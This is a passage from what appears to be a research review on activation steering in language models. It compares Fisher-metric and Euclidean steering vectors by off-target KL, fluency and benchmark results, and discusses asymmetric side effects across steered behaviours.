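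Picozzi provides some evidence over longer stretches of text. Picozzi learned one steering vector from four prompts and limited its side effects with a metric averaged over four reference prompts. At the same effect on the first four prompts, Euclidean vectors caused 2.9 to 6.3 times as much total KL as the vectors learned with this metric, measured over the reference prompts' continuations. The vectors also shifted outputs on eight new prompts in the intended direction on average, in all 24 combinations of model, objective and strength. But Picozzi measured side effects on the same reference prompts used to compute the metric, and on fixed continuations instead of text generated by the steered models.

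Two smaller checks suggest that large reductions in off-target KL may not be visible in ordinary use. On a 20-question multiple-choice test, Picozzi found no difference between Fisher and Euclidean steering, even though their off-target KL differed by a factor of 36 to 50. Each question is worth five percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a small loss of ability. In another experiment, on editing facts in GPT-2-XL, Euclidean steps caused 4.2 times as much off-target KL as Fisher steps, but the fluency scores were close, at 3.74 for Euclidean and 3.84 for Fisher.

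Studies of other steering methods show why we need more direct tests. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), stronger steering eventually stopped increasing the intended effect, while perplexity and repetition got sharply worse. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering for compassion with one method at high strength lengthened responses from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. KL on a fixed text can't measure a change in length, although it might reflect a lower probability of stopping.

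Fluency and skill don't necessarily decline together. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations instead of adding a vector, mostly preserved benchmark accuracy, though accuracy clearly dropped for one 3-billion-parameter model at some rotation angles. Perplexity isn't a safe substitute for reading the output. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) cites several earlier studies that found it an unreliable measure of text quality, partly because predictable, repetitive text can score well.

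Averages can hide the worst failures. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) counted 942 severe losses of fluency, and 915 of them came from one combination of model, behaviour and steering schedule. In that combination, the number rose from 30 with three steered layers to 624 with five. A median over all combinations would hardly change if this one became unusable. For the same reason, FishBack's median ratios don't show how bad its worst cases were.

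Steering can also change behaviours that a researcher didn't think to measure. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering towards each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Side effects were widespread, and similarity between steering directions explained at most 23% of them. The paper's forecasting method, however, could predict which behaviours would change and in which direction. The effects were often asymmetric, so steering towards A could strengthen B even though steering towards B weakened A.

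Gradients allow this kind of asymmetry when the steering vectors come from averages, as in CAA. To first order, adding A's vector changes B by q_Bᵀv_A, while adding B's vector changes A by q_Aᵀv_B, and these changes can have opposite signs. The similarity between v_A and v_B doesn't determine either change. With small Fisher steps from the same activation, both changes have the sign of q_AᵀG⁺q_B, so the two behaviours must either strengthen each other or weaken each other. Repeating the 67-behaviour experiment with such steps would test whether this symmetry holds at useful steering strengths and in text the model generates.
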